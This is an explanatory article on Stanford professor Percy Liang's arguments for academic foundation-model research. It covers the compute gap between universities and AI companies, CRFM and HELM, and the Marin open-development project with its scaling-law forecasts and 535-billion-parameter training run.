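# Percy Liang on the role of universities and access to compute in foundation model research

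## What is the compute gap, and how did Percy Liang come to argue about it?

Percy Liang is a computer science professor at Stanford University who studies large AI models, the kind behind products such as ChatGPT. Since 2021 he has argued that universities should keep studying and building these models, although companies have far more computing power, or compute. Researchers measure compute in chips, hours of chip time, or the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) a job takes. The compute gap is the difference between the compute available to university researchers and that available to the largest AI companies.

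Foundation models are models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which Liang directs, coined the term in 2021. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. Because capability is hard to rank, Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* ranks models by training compute instead, and counts a model as frontier if it was in the top ten when it was released.

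### What training consumes

Most foundation models are language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The model outputs a guess, and a program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right token slightly more likely next time. Leading models go through tens of trillions of tokens in runs of more than 100 days, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The index is a yearly survey of AI by the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which CRFM is part of.

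A short formula gives the amount of arithmetic. It appears in Summify's *Stanford CS336 Language Modeling from Scratch*, an automated summary of the first lecture in a course that Liang teaches:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from two operations per parameter to produce each guess (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to calculate the adjustment. A common rule of thumb is to train a model on roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Compute then rises with the square of the model's size. A model ten times larger also needs ten times as much text, so training it takes a hundred times as many operations.

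According to Summify, the second lecture estimated that training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take 143 days on 1,024 H100s, the Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs) that the industry now uses as a unit of measure. The estimate agrees with the formula if each chip runs at about half its rated speed, which engineers consider good. The same job would take a century on four H100s, even if they had enough memory for the model, which they don't. Stanford CS336 itself faces a smaller version of the problem and limits enrollment because of the compute its assignments need.

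Besides chips and text, training a large model requires engineers who can divide it among thousands of chips and keep the traffic between them from slowing everything down. It also requires many smaller runs beforehand to find out what works. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that companies use most of their research compute for such experiments, for generating artificial training data and for models they never release. Even a university that found the money for one big run would lack the means to prepare for it.

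Costs have climbed accordingly. Google spent less than $1,000 in 2017 on its first transformer, the design that most language models have used since, and almost $200 million worth of compute in 2023 on Gemini Ultra, according to *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, an HAI brief (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024). Epoch AI found that the cost of training a frontier model grew by a factor of 2.4 each year. Compute has grown faster than cost because each new generation of chips does more arithmetic per dollar. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the training compute of notable models has doubled about every five months.

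### How wide the gap is

The HAI brief compared two purchases announced in the same week, 300 H100s by Princeton and 350,000 by Meta. Klyman and colleagues concluded that companies had over 1,000 times more compute than universities and that no university in the world could build a frontier system on a par with industry's. They were arguing for public money, and the comparison suits that purpose because it sets one cluster at one university against the purchases of a company with billions of users to serve. Other universities in the brief had somewhat more H100s than Princeton (Harvard 384, the University of Texas at Austin 600), but Meta's purchase was still hundreds of times larger.

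Those numbers are now out of date, and the newest ones cover companies and universities separately. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents. UT Austin claims to have the most AI computing power in academia in *UT Eclipses 5,000 GPUs To Increase Dominance in Open-Source AI* (2025), and Harvard's Kempner Institute has announced an expansion of its cluster. For individual researchers, Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey of academics in AI.

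| Who | Compute | As of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 H100-equivalents | December 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 H100-equivalents | December 2025 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 H100-equivalents | December 2025 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 H100-equivalents | December 2025 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 H100-equivalents | December 2025 |
| UT Austin | more than 5,000 GPUs | November 2025, most not yet installed |
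| Harvard (Kempner Institute) | 1,144 GPUs of several types | after the expansion |
| Typical academic AI researcher | about 4 GPUs at a time | 2024 survey |

The company figures are medians with wide margins of error; Google DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. By the medians, OpenAI had about 1,500 chips for every one at Harvard's institute and about 350 for every one at Texas. The Texas ratio overstates OpenAI's lead, because more than 4,000 of the Texas chips are Nvidia's newer Blackwells, each of which does the work of two or three H100s. But most of those Blackwells are going into Horizon, a national supercomputer that researchers elsewhere will share. OpenAI also spent only about half of its 2025 compute on research and training, and the rest on answering users' requests, so counting only research compute would roughly halve both ratios. "A thousand times" is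 therefore still a fair order of magnitude for a rich university, though it overstates the gap for the best equipped one.

Universities have been buying chips quickly, but companies have been buying them faster. By Epoch AI's count, the total computing power of public-sector AI supercomputers has grown by a factor of 1.8 a year and that of private ones by 2.7, which raised the private share of the world total from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The fastest university supercomputer in the United States, at the Texas A&M System, ranked 66th in the world in June 2026.

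Epoch AI's counts of "notable" models clearly show the effect on who builds models. The HAI brief gave 51 from industry and 15 from academia for 2023. The AI Index gives 87 from industry, one from academia and five from collaborations between the two for 2025. Epoch AI's staff pick these models by hand, for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or heavy citation, and they keep adding older ones. Counts from different years are therefore not strictly comparable, but the fall in the academic count from 15 to one is too large for this to explain.

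Academics still publish widely on foundation models despite the compute gap. For *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected about 6,500 papers from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. Academics were senior authors on 4,851 and industry researchers on 1,425. The median accepted paper used four GPUs. That figure is uncertain because only about one paper in six reported a number of GPUs, and when Hao and colleagues surveyed authors, nearly half of those they could check had used more than their papers showed. Even so, a low number is plausible given what the papers studied. Almost half examined how finished models behave in use, and another third adapted models that somebody else had trained. Only 13% dealt with pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from raw text, and those papers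 used significantly more GPUs than the rest. So academics can study foundation models in large numbers, but the compute gap keeps most of them out of pre-training.

AI researchers have moved to the companies that have the chips. Klyman and colleagues wrote that new AI PhDs went to universities and companies in equal numbers in 2011, but that by 2020 nearly 70% chose industry, where a research scientist at a company such as Meta earned $335,000, compared with $113,000 for the average computer science professor. The gap is much larger among the best-paid 1% of AI researchers, who earn $1.94 million a year in companies and $392,000 in universities, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper cited in 爱范儿's Chinese news article *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026). Companies also attract researchers with better resources. The Berkeley professor Joey Gonzalez said that anyone with industry's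 research resources would find it very hard to go back to graduate students with hardly any equipment, according to a report by The Information that 张 quotes in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. Company staff also work with models months ahead of anything the public can use, as Chandar and Frazier (2026) note in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*.

There is one sign of movement the other way. According to a summary of HAI's index, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose 22% from 2022 to 2024, and the additional graduates took jobs in academia.

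### How Liang changed his mind

Liang did not start out as an enthusiast for large models. He received his first degree from MIT in 2004 and his doctorate from Berkeley in 2011, according to Stanford Engineering's *Percy Liang*. He was drawn to the field by the question of how children come to understand a language when all they hear is strings of speech. As a student he trained small statistical language models, and he was excited when they learned on their own to tell the names of cities from the days of the week.

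At Stanford he spent years on semantic parsing, which translates a question in ordinary English into a formal query that a computer can run against a database. Its rigor attracted him, because such a system computes its answer instead of finding a likely passage or making something up. But most of the world is not a database, as he explained in a 2023 interview, No Priors' *what is the role of academia in the age of scaling AI?* He moved on to question answering over ordinary text and helped create SQuAD, a widely used test of it. He also worked on adversarial evaluation, the design of inputs that make a model fail, and came to think that the models of the day were "really kind of broken in a deep way".

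That remark comes from CS224U Podcast's *Podcast episode* (2022), a long conversation with his Stanford colleague Chris Potts and the best account of his change of mind. The cause was GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token, but a user could type an instruction and perhaps a few examples, such as sentences with their labels, and GPT-3 would continue the pattern without further training. Researchers call this in-context learning. It was emergent, meaning that nobody had designed it in and smaller models had not shown it.

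Liang started CRFM in 2021 in response to GPT-3. "I would not have started a center based on BERT," he told Potts, referring to a model Google released in 2018. BERT had raised scores across a wide range of tests, and Liang found it impressive, but researchers normally trained it further for each new task, so they still ended up with one system per task. With GPT-3, one model could do them all, and the idea of a separate "task", around which his field had organized itself, began to break down.

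He kept some of his old doubts, and in the same conversation he called foundation models fundamentally dissatisfying in one respect, because a model that emerges from data will never be correct by construction, as a semantic parser can be. He turned to them anyway because that was where the uncertainty and the progress were. This history makes him a more credible witness, since he had built his reputation on a different approach and had to give much of it up.

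Liang also stands to gain professionally, and in one case financially, if researchers get more compute and open models do well. The biography for *Marin* (2026), his invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, lists his professorship, CRFM and two companies he co-founded: Together AI, which sells computing services for open models, and Simile AI, which builds simulations of how people behave. He and the engineer David Hall also started Marin, a project that trains language models in public. These interests are no reason to dismiss his arguments.

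Near the end of the 2022 conversation, Potts asked where CRFM ought to be in thirty years. Liang worried that models were becoming so expensive that the organizations able to build the most advanced ones might soon be few enough to "count on one hand". Ownership of the hardware has since become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A larger group of companies builds models, partly because some, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, rent most of their chips. More than a dozen companies produced notable models in 2025. Liang hoped that the world could avoid the future he described through technology that opened the models up and "other types of action", with centers like his at other universities. Potts suggested that this would take lobbyists in Washington, and Liang said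 that a later director could send them.

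## What does Liang say universities can do that companies will not?

CRFM grew out of an idea to replicate GPT-3. Liang had asked Chris Ré, a Stanford colleague who works on machine-learning systems, why Stanford shouldn't train its own GPT-3. He told the CS224U Podcast in June 2022 that it was "almost kind of a whimsical thought experiment". He took the idea to Fei-Fei Li, Chris Manning and others at HAI, and they came to think that a replica, however impressive, would not be enough. In the spring of 2021, Liang went around the university asking what else academics could contribute.

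Liang said that universities have experts in many fields besides computer science and that they have no product to sell. The center started with more than 175 researchers from at least ten departments, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)* (2021). Liang's closest collaborators outside computer science included the political philosopher Rob Reich, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the legal scholar Dan Ho and the biomedical researcher Russ Altman. The center would still train models, but to study and improve them.

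CRFM made the case at length in its first report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021), and asked who would determine the future of a technology that hardly anyone outside industry was building. Liang conceived the report and led the writing with Rishi Bommasani. More than 100 people took part, and not all of them held every view in it, so it is best read as the center's position rather than Liang's alone.

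Bommasani and colleagues argued that if companies ask ethicists to look at a model only after designing it, the important decisions have already been made. They wanted social scientists, lawyers and philosophers involved from the start, and universities have the widest range of such people in one place.

The other argument concerns incentives. Bommasani and colleagues argued that technology companies have little reason to build things for the poor, just as drug companies have little reason to develop malaria treatments for people who can't pay. They also argued that technology companies have little reason to consider harms to others, such as lost jobs. No single company gains much from creating an open system that many people can help develop. Universities, by contrast, exist to produce knowledge that anyone can use.

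The malaria comparison gives good reason to expect companies to neglect some work, but it doesn't show that universities will take it up. Academics have their own incentives, such as publishing often and being first, which don't always favor what the public needs most. Bommasani and colleagues also conceded that companies would ultimately decide how to deploy the models. Academia's role was to offer "distinctive guidance", which companies can ignore.

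### Liang's division of labor

Liang told No Priors in early 2023 that he advises his students to rely on academia's competitive advantage, which he thinks has changed. When he was a graduate student, computer vision and question answering didn't work, and the job of academics was to get them working. Companies can now do much of that by adding data and computing power. But in his view, they had not explained why the models work. Nobody could say with much rigor how the training data shapes a model's behavior, how much weight to give each kind of data, or what the model should be trained to predict.

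He gave the transformer as an example of something academics should question. He thought it was good enough for companies to press ahead with, but saw no scientific reason to believe it was the best design. Ré and his students had already built alternatives that matched it at smaller sizes without attention, the transformer's central operation. But a design that does well in a small model may lose its advantage in a large one, and Liang acknowledged that somebody still has to run the large test. Academics who propose an alternative often can't settle whether it is better.

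For Liang, explaining the models also meant understanding how they affect society. CRFM's members were studying copyright, the economy, disinformation and what happens when one model makes decisions about the same person in many areas of life.

Academics can also invent methods that cost little to develop and that companies then use at scale. Liang gave two examples, both from Stanford research groups, in Imbue's *Percy Liang, Stanford* (2024).

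- **FlashAttention** speeds up attention, the step in which a transformer works out how much each token should draw on every other; standard software wrote the resulting table of scores to the chip's large, slow memory and then read it back. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough for the chip's fast memory, which gives the same result in much less time.
- **Direct preference optimization** simplifies the training that makes a model's answers more to people's liking, for which companies had trained a second model to score answers and then used reinforcement learning (a form of trial and error) to raise the first model's scores. The new method skips the second model and adjusts the first one directly, so that the answers people preferred become more probable relative to the ones they rejected.

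Liang said FlashAttention is now everywhere in industry. The two examples are good evidence that influential work is possible on a small budget, but weaker evidence that companies won't do such work themselves, since the transformer came from Google. Universities and companies differ more in whether they share the results. Academics routinely publish faster methods, while a company may prefer to keep them secret.

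### Testing models as a neutral party

Liang thinks academics can evaluate models at least as well as people with far more compute, because the work depends on careful thought and on having no stake in the result. His main example is HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which CRFM published in late 2022.

Most benchmarks at the time were collections of tasks, each with its own score, usually for accuracy. A researcher might test question answering in one place and gender bias in another. Liang thought this missed the point, because a system that answers questions should be unbiased while it answers them. HELM therefore crossed uses with measures. It put 30 models through 42 scenarios, such as answering questions or summarizing documents, and applied up to seven metrics:

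- accuracy
- calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right)
- robustness
- fairness
- bias
- toxicity
- efficiency

The models included open ones and commercial ones from AI21, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI. CRFM published everything on a website, including the individual prompts and answers, so readers could see how a model failed as well as how often.

That first edition came out before GPT-4, and within three months so many new models had appeared that CRFM began updating the results every two weeks. ChatGPT also changed what people asked models to do, from answering set questions to writing emails and giving advice, so CRFM had to add scenarios. Liang called such benchmarks a drop in the bucket, since they cover only a few thousand examples of everything a model might do, and he said that CRFM did not certify models that did well.

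If test questions were in a model's training data, the model may be recalling the answers, and even a neutral evaluator has no sure way of telling without seeing the data. Universities can expose developers' secrecy about this, but they can't overcome it by testing. In late 2024, Liang told Air Street Press about a study he co-authored, in which the developers of only nine of 30 language models had disclosed enough to show whether their reported scores were meaningful. He cited GPT-4 as a warning because it had solved programming problems from before 2021 perfectly but scored zero on newer ones.

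### Questions too large for one company

Liang told Imbue that some problems belong to society as a whole, and he doubted that companies would work on them. The one he raises most often is payment for data. Writers, artists and photographers produce the material that models learn from, and most of them get neither credit nor money.

In 2022 he had described an alternative to Potts in which every piece of writing or art would carry terms that its creator could change or withdraw, and organizations that profited from the work would pay the creator some of the money. This requires data attribution, a reliable way to trace a model's output to the training material behind it. Liang had worked on a limited version of data attribution years earlier, and he admitted to Imbue that he had no technical answer for the full version.

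His doubt about companies is reasonable here. A company that paid every creator would bear a cost its competitors avoided, so none has much reason to go first. A university can work on attribution without that worry, although it can't make anyone adopt the result.

Liang is less convincing on the related question of whose values a model should reflect, because at least one company has done some work on it. He told Imbue that a single organization could not decide this behind closed doors and that the public should have a say. But Anthropic had already tried something similar in 2023 with Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans helped draft the principles for training a model. The experiment was small, and it left a single company in charge, which was part of what Liang objected to.

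### Staying out of the race

Liang's last piece of advice was to avoid competing head-on with the big labs. According to Tubegraph's automated summary of his October 2024 interview with Unsupervised Learning, *Co-Founder of Together.AI Percy Liang on What’s Next in Research*, he recommended research that is "orthogonal" to the companies' progress, meaning the next model release should either help it or make no difference to it. In 2022, he had similarly told Potts that he didn't think CRFM would ever compete with OpenAI or Google at scaling up models.

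He gave generative agents as an example of research that gains from better models. He and his colleagues had built a simulated town of 25 characters, each run by a language model with instructions to live an ordinary day, and watched what social behavior emerged. A better language model makes the characters more believable, so each new release improves the experiment.

CRFM had already followed the companies' path and been overtaken. With the company Mosaic, it trained a small model, BioMedLM, on biomedical articles. BioMedLM held the best result on questions from the US medical licensing exam for a while, until Google beat it with a model about 200 times its size, by Liang's estimate. He pointed out that the small model may still be the better choice for a hospital that has to watch its costs.

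According to the Tubegraph summary, Liang also recommends that academics rediscover and publish what companies keep secret, such as how to judge and weight training data. A company that already knew the answer would see this as wasted effort, but everyone else would learn something new.

### How independent is a university?

Much of this depends on academics being free to criticize companies. When Potts asked what was special about an academic center, Liang said its independence was the one point that "can't really be negotiated". Potts wanted to agree, but he was worried because his students often went to work for the big technology companies, which also often funded research like his. He wondered whether this was already affecting what he was willing to say. As the previous section described, most new AI PhDs were choosing industry by 2020, so the worry applies well beyond Stanford.

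Liang called it a tough question and answered with a comparison to computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in software tells the maker first, because criminals could use the flaw if it were published at once. If the maker fails to fix it, the researcher goes public. CRFM would treat faults in models the same way, being constructive at first and critical later if necessary.

Potts then posed a harder case, in which a company that has spent heavily on a model lets CRFM examine it in good faith. CRFM finds that the model is unsafe in a way nobody can repair, and the company refuses to withdraw it. Potts asked what CRFM would do. Liang said it would be interesting when that came up, but he did not say that CRFM would publish its findings. He added that companies know more than outsiders about actual harms, and he moved on to the need for transparency and shared rules about releasing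 models.

The comparison with security has two other weaknesses. Software makers can usually patch a flaw, but Liang had doubted earlier in the conversation that patching works for language models, because a model trained out of one bad behavior may then show another. The comparison also covers only what happens after someone has found a fault. Potts was worried about an earlier, less visible problem, that a researcher concerned about a grant or a student's job may never look for faults.

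The question is a practical one for Stanford CRFM because companies help fund it. An undated CRFM web page lists Google, the McGovern Foundation, Schmidt Futures (the philanthropy of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt) and HAI as supporters, without giving amounts. It also thanks AI21, Aleph Alpha, Anthropic, Cohere, OpenAI and Microsoft for free use of their models, and Microsoft, Google and Together for compute. Other companies can contribute through HAI's membership program.

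HELM tested models from five of the six companies that gave free access. That access makes large evaluations affordable, but a company that disliked its results could withdraw it. Together is a special case because Liang and Ré are among its founders. Contrary Research dates its founding to June 2022, the month the conversation with Potts came out. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which Liang co-wrote, covers the benefits and risks of open models. Its acknowledgements credit Schmidt Futures, the McGovern Foundation and an HAI grant program, but no company.

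CRFM has still graded its supporters. In October 2023 it published the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored ten developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The ten included Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Stanford HAI. A low score is embarrassing, but it harms a company far less than withdrawing a product would, so the index is only a mild version of Potts's test. It is fair to call CRFM more independent than a company's own staff, but Liang's stronger claim, that its independence is beyond negotiation, has less support.

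### What companies now do themselves

Liang's division of labor assumed that companies would leave certain work undone, but they now do more of it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all publish research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In 2024, Anthropic reported finding millions of concepts inside Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. Companies also publish benchmarks and the results of their safety tests.

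Liang assigned the job of explaining models to universities, but company researchers are better placed than academics to do it for closed models. Interpretability research requires a model's weights (its trained parameters) and preferably its training data, and most leading companies share neither. Liang made this point himself in the 2024 interview, according to Tubegraph. Academics can study models whose weights anyone can download, and Liang told Air Street Press that Meta's Llama had made possible safety research that might not otherwise have happened. But only the companies can fully check whether findings from those models hold for the most advanced closed ones.

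However, companies still choose what to publish, and HAI's leaders think companies are publishing less. In Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), John Etchemendy, James Landay, Fei-Fei Li and Chris Manning wrote that Google DeepMind no longer released technical details of its leading models and held some papers back for six months. They added that Meta had announced drastic cuts to its fundamental research unit and that OpenAI favored blog posts over peer-reviewed papers. They concluded that universities must now carry open science forward.

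They relied on examples and gave no count of papers, and their history gives universities slightly too much credit. Two of the open tools they praised, TensorFlow and PyTorch, came from Google and Facebook. Companies also kept publishing, and accounted for more than a fifth of the foundation-model papers at leading conferences from 2022 to 2024. But the examples concern the most advanced models, which outsiders know least about. Liang had expected this secrecy. In 2023 he called the retreat from openness "very natural", because the models cost so much to train and gave their owners an advantage.

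Neutral evaluation has held up better as a role for universities, though they now share it with non-profits such as METR and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which have staff who do little else. Universities still have their range of disciplines, and HELM has expanded into more of them, adding tests for medicine and finance by 2024.

Etchemendy and his co-authors wrote that universities had too little compute and data and the wrong balance of researchers and software engineers, and so could not train the specialists the field demands. They proposed "team science", in which academics from several disciplines work with professional engineers in larger groups. Landay, who now leads HAI, sees its merger with Stanford Data Science as a chance to build the infrastructure for such work, according to Stanford University (2026).

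Landay has since asked for more than Liang did. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), he said that universities should build and study leading-edge systems themselves rather than settle for substitutes or paid access to a company's model. That is hard to reconcile with staying out of the race, but it follows from what CRFM argued in 2021. Bommasani and colleagues warned then against leaving ethical questions to audits of finished systems, and HELM and the transparency index are both audits of that kind.

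## Why does he want universities to train models as well as study them?

Liang at first made a more modest case for training models than Landay did. In 2022 he told the CS224U Podcast that some research was almost impossible without moderate scale, because of emergent behavior. A researcher with only small models could not have studied in-context learning, for instance.

Pieced together from his interviews and from Marin's documents, the argument has three steps:

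1. Some abilities and faults appear only in larger models, so a result from a small model is a hypothesis that somebody has to test on a larger one.
2. Companies have the larger models, but outsiders can't see what went into them, let alone change it and train the model again.
3. Researchers therefore need models of their own, large enough to show the behavior they want to explain.

To learn whether a certain kind of text gives a model some ability, a researcher would train one model with that text and another without it, then compare them. Someone who pays for access to a company's model can only examine the finished product. Liang ran into this limit in 2023, when he was asked about emergent abilities on the podcast No Priors. He mentioned how well the newest models followed instructions but couldn't tell how much of that had emerged and how much came from the "secret sauce" companies add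 in training, which makes such abilities hard for outsiders to explain.

He thought that models of about 20 billion parameters would give researchers a lot of value, although GPT-3 had 175 billion. This figure was rough, since the necessary size depends on the behavior being studied. BioMedLM was also modest in size. Google's much larger model overtook it, but a model can be useful in an experiment without holding a record.

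### Open weights, open source and open development

Models such as Meta's Llama 3 are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters, run the model and adapt it. Liang told Air Street Press in 2024 that people wrongly call such models open-source. He reserves that term for models released with their training code and full information about their data. One practical reason for the distinction is that a model often loses old abilities when trained further on new material, which is harder to prevent without knowing the original data.

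Few well-known models meet his standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with the data recipe that the official open-source definition requires. Liang did name several projects he considered truly open-source, including OLMo from the research institute AI2.

Even a complete release leaves out the failed experiments and the reasons for each decision. Liang and Hall designed Marin to include them, which Liang calls open development. Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford’s Marin foundation model*, called the project an "open lab". The Chinese technology site Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026) describes the procedure:

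1. A researcher opens an issue, a public discussion page, on the code-sharing site GitHub and states the goal and hypothesis of an experiment.
2. The researcher submits the exact set-up as code.
3. Others, including outsiders, can review it.
4. The experiment runs while anyone can watch its measurements on a public web page.
5. The results stay on record whether or not the experiment worked.

Stating a hypothesis beforehand makes it harder to forget the experiments that failed, which is why medical researchers register their trials. Marin also registers forecasts for its large runs. In *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, Liang (2026) wrote, "We want to know it'll be good before we even start training."

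Public training began before Marin. Huxiu points out that the BigScience project published its logs in 2022 while it trained BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. Marin goes further by making this the normal way of working, starting with the first small experiment.

Other researchers have already used the records. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a study of why scaling laws are hard to estimate, used data from Marin and from two papers by DeepMind and Meta. Marin's data was public, but other researchers had needed to recover the companies' numbers from the published graphs.

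*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether language models can predict how a training run will go. In one example, Claude Opus 5 forecast the later stages of a small Marin run. Its average error was 0.58 when it saw only the early part of the curve, but 0.045 when it also had the run's settings, code and description. This is only one run, but it suggests that the curve alone leaves out much of the information useful for predicting the rest of a run.

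### What Marin has built

Marin's newer models are mixtures of experts. Most of their parameters sit in separate blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of these. The parameters used for a given token are called active, and they largely determine how much compute training takes. The compute figures below come from the project or from the formula 6 × N × D, with active parameters as N.

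| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | about 6 × 10²³ |
| Marin 32B | 32 billion | 32 billion | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Largest Delphi model | 25 billion | 25 billion | 1 × 10²³ |
| Marin 129B | 129 billion | 16 billion | about 1 × 10²³ |
| Snowball | 67 billion | 2 billion | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Marin 535B | 535 billion | 23 billion | about 2.6 × 10²⁴ |

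Marin originally aimed to match Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a fully open-source model. Marin 8B matched or beat it on 16 of 19 tests, according to the *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026). Its average score was only slightly higher, at 66.6 against 65.3. According to Marin's retrospective, questions from many of these tests had turned up in the training data, and Llama had the same problem. So even a fully open model had the problem Liang complains of, although in this case outsiders can measure it.

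The retrospective also discusses the team's mistakes openly. The team trained on 2.7 trillion tokens before noticing that one setting came from an older version of Llama. It also changed the data several times because it was running out of text or had more time than expected.

Marin 32B went less smoothly. Liang publicly posted a graph of its training that showed spikes, or sudden jumps in the model's error. Marin reported that some readers told the team the run was doomed, while others thought it would recover. The spikes later became persistent. Partway through training, the team solved the problem by adding a step to the model that keeps the numbers inside attention from growing too large. Hall wrote that the model "somehow limped across the finish line" and turned out pretty good.

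Snowball has less than a tenth of Marin 32B's active parameters and used a tenth of the compute, yet it beats Marin 32B on the tests the team originally used for the larger model. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, put Snowball nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. One reason is that there is little good public data for the later stages of training, in which a model learns to solve problems and carry out tasks. Other small labs buy such data privately.

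Snowball was also the first Marin model with substantial contributions from researchers outside Stanford and Open Athena, the non-profit that now runs the project with Stanford. These researchers came from Berkeley and a supercomputing center in Jülich, Germany. Although open development lets anyone watch and take part, insiders did most of the work on Marin for its first two years.

### How well small models predict large ones

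A common objection to academic work on small models is that the results may not carry over to large ones. Scaling laws partly answer it. They predict a model's loss, which measures how poorly it guesses the next token (lower is better). A simple scaling law has this form:

L(C) = E + A / C^α

L is the loss and C is the compute. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers train a series of small models, find the values of E, A and α that fit the results best, and extend the curve to larger values of C.

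Marin tested this with Delphi, a set of 88 training runs that follow one recipe. The team fitted its law to the smaller runs, published a forecast and then trained a model with about 300 times as much compute as the largest of them. The loss came within 0.2% of the forecast, according to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a copy of the team's description. (The factor of 300 refers to compute. The number of parameters grew by much less.)

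Outsiders have since improved on the forecast. *Meta Models* (2026) used the smaller runs to predict seven larger ones. Its method had an average error of 0.009, half the Delphi team's 0.018, while a standard scaling law fitted to the same runs missed by 0.149. The new method's error was still larger at the farthest budget (0.032) than at the nearest (0.005).

An academic researcher with an alternative to the transformer can now train both designs at several small sizes and see whether the alternative's advantage shrinks as the models get larger. If the advantage holds steady, the researcher has a much better reason to ask for a large test.

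However, Delphi's success also raises an objection to the first step of Liang's argument: if small models predicted everything about large ones, nobody would need to train large ones for research. The argument still holds because loss is an average over all kinds of text and doesn't directly determine a model's abilities. When Marin trained its 8B model on more text from sources such as Wikipedia and scientific papers, the loss on similar text fell, but scores on tasks didn't improve. The team attributed this to the lack of multiple-choice questions and other test-like examples in such sources.

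To forecast scores on three well-known tests of knowledge, programming and arithmetic, the Delphi team also had to use patterns found across existing models. Nobody can use this method to forecast abilities that no one has thought to test for, which are the kind that surprised Liang in GPT-3.

Small runs also guide Marin's choice of training text. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the team collected 152 open datasets and sorted the text into 200 groups by topic and quality. The team then trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures and used the results to estimate which mixture would score best. Such experiments can help answer Liang's question about how to weight data, and only someone who controls the training can run them. The team also deleted any document that shared 13 consecutive words with a test, though this check would miss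 a reworded question.

### The 535-billion-parameter run

In August 2026, Marin began training by far its largest model, on 768 Nvidia chips that a private foundation paid for. The plan was to use about 18.75 trillion tokens. With 23 billion active parameters, the formula gives:

6 × (23 × 10⁹) × (18.75 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations

Liang's announcement put the total at about 2.7 × 10²⁴, according to Huxiu. The small difference is unsurprising because the formula leaves out some computation, such as comparing tokens with one another in attention.

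Training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. Marin's run therefore used roughly eight times the compute of GPT-3, the model Liang had whimsically proposed to copy in 2021. The leading models now use much more compute. Figures in Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) imply that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, used about 25 times as much as GPT-3, or three times as much as Marin's run.

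Companies rarely publish such figures for their closed models, but their hardware gives some idea of the gap. Marin's chips have about as much computing power as 1,500 to 2,300 H100s. OpenAI had roughly a thousand times that much at the end of 2025, though it divides it among many projects and its users. Compute is only a rough guide to quality, since Magic, a small company, used about a fiftieth of the compute to match DeepSeek's model at predicting text.

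Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gave 1 December as the end date for pre-training and linked to a public forecast of the model's loss on Paloma, a standard collection of texts. According to Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026), the run finished early, on 5 November, after 18 trillion tokens. In early September, about two weeks into the run, Hall wrote that the loss was matching the predictions so far. Marin's two previous mixture-of-experts models both ended within 1% of their targets.

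The final loss tests the forecast less cleanly than Delphi's did. The team changed the data mixture during the run, and Open Athena had said from the start that it would keep improving the model and that the forecast was for minimum performance. A result better than the forecast could therefore come from those later improvements.

Dial led the design, and his account shows how the need for predictability limited what the team could change. The two earlier runs had been stable, and a large departure from their design would have made that evidence much less useful, so it was worth considering only if it promised a big advantage. This was sensible for a team with borrowed chips and a December deadline. But Liang had named the transformer as something academics should question, and Landay wants universities to test new designs at scale. Marin's biggest run included newer components, but it was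 a poor place for a radical experiment.

Dial also explains why the model doesn't have to be the best. A model meant to bring open research closer to the frontier loses value only gradually as its quality falls, whereas a model that people are meant to choose over all others is worth little if a better one exists. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks academics waste money by training second-rate models, but it depends on the gap staying small enough for the findings to apply to the leading models.

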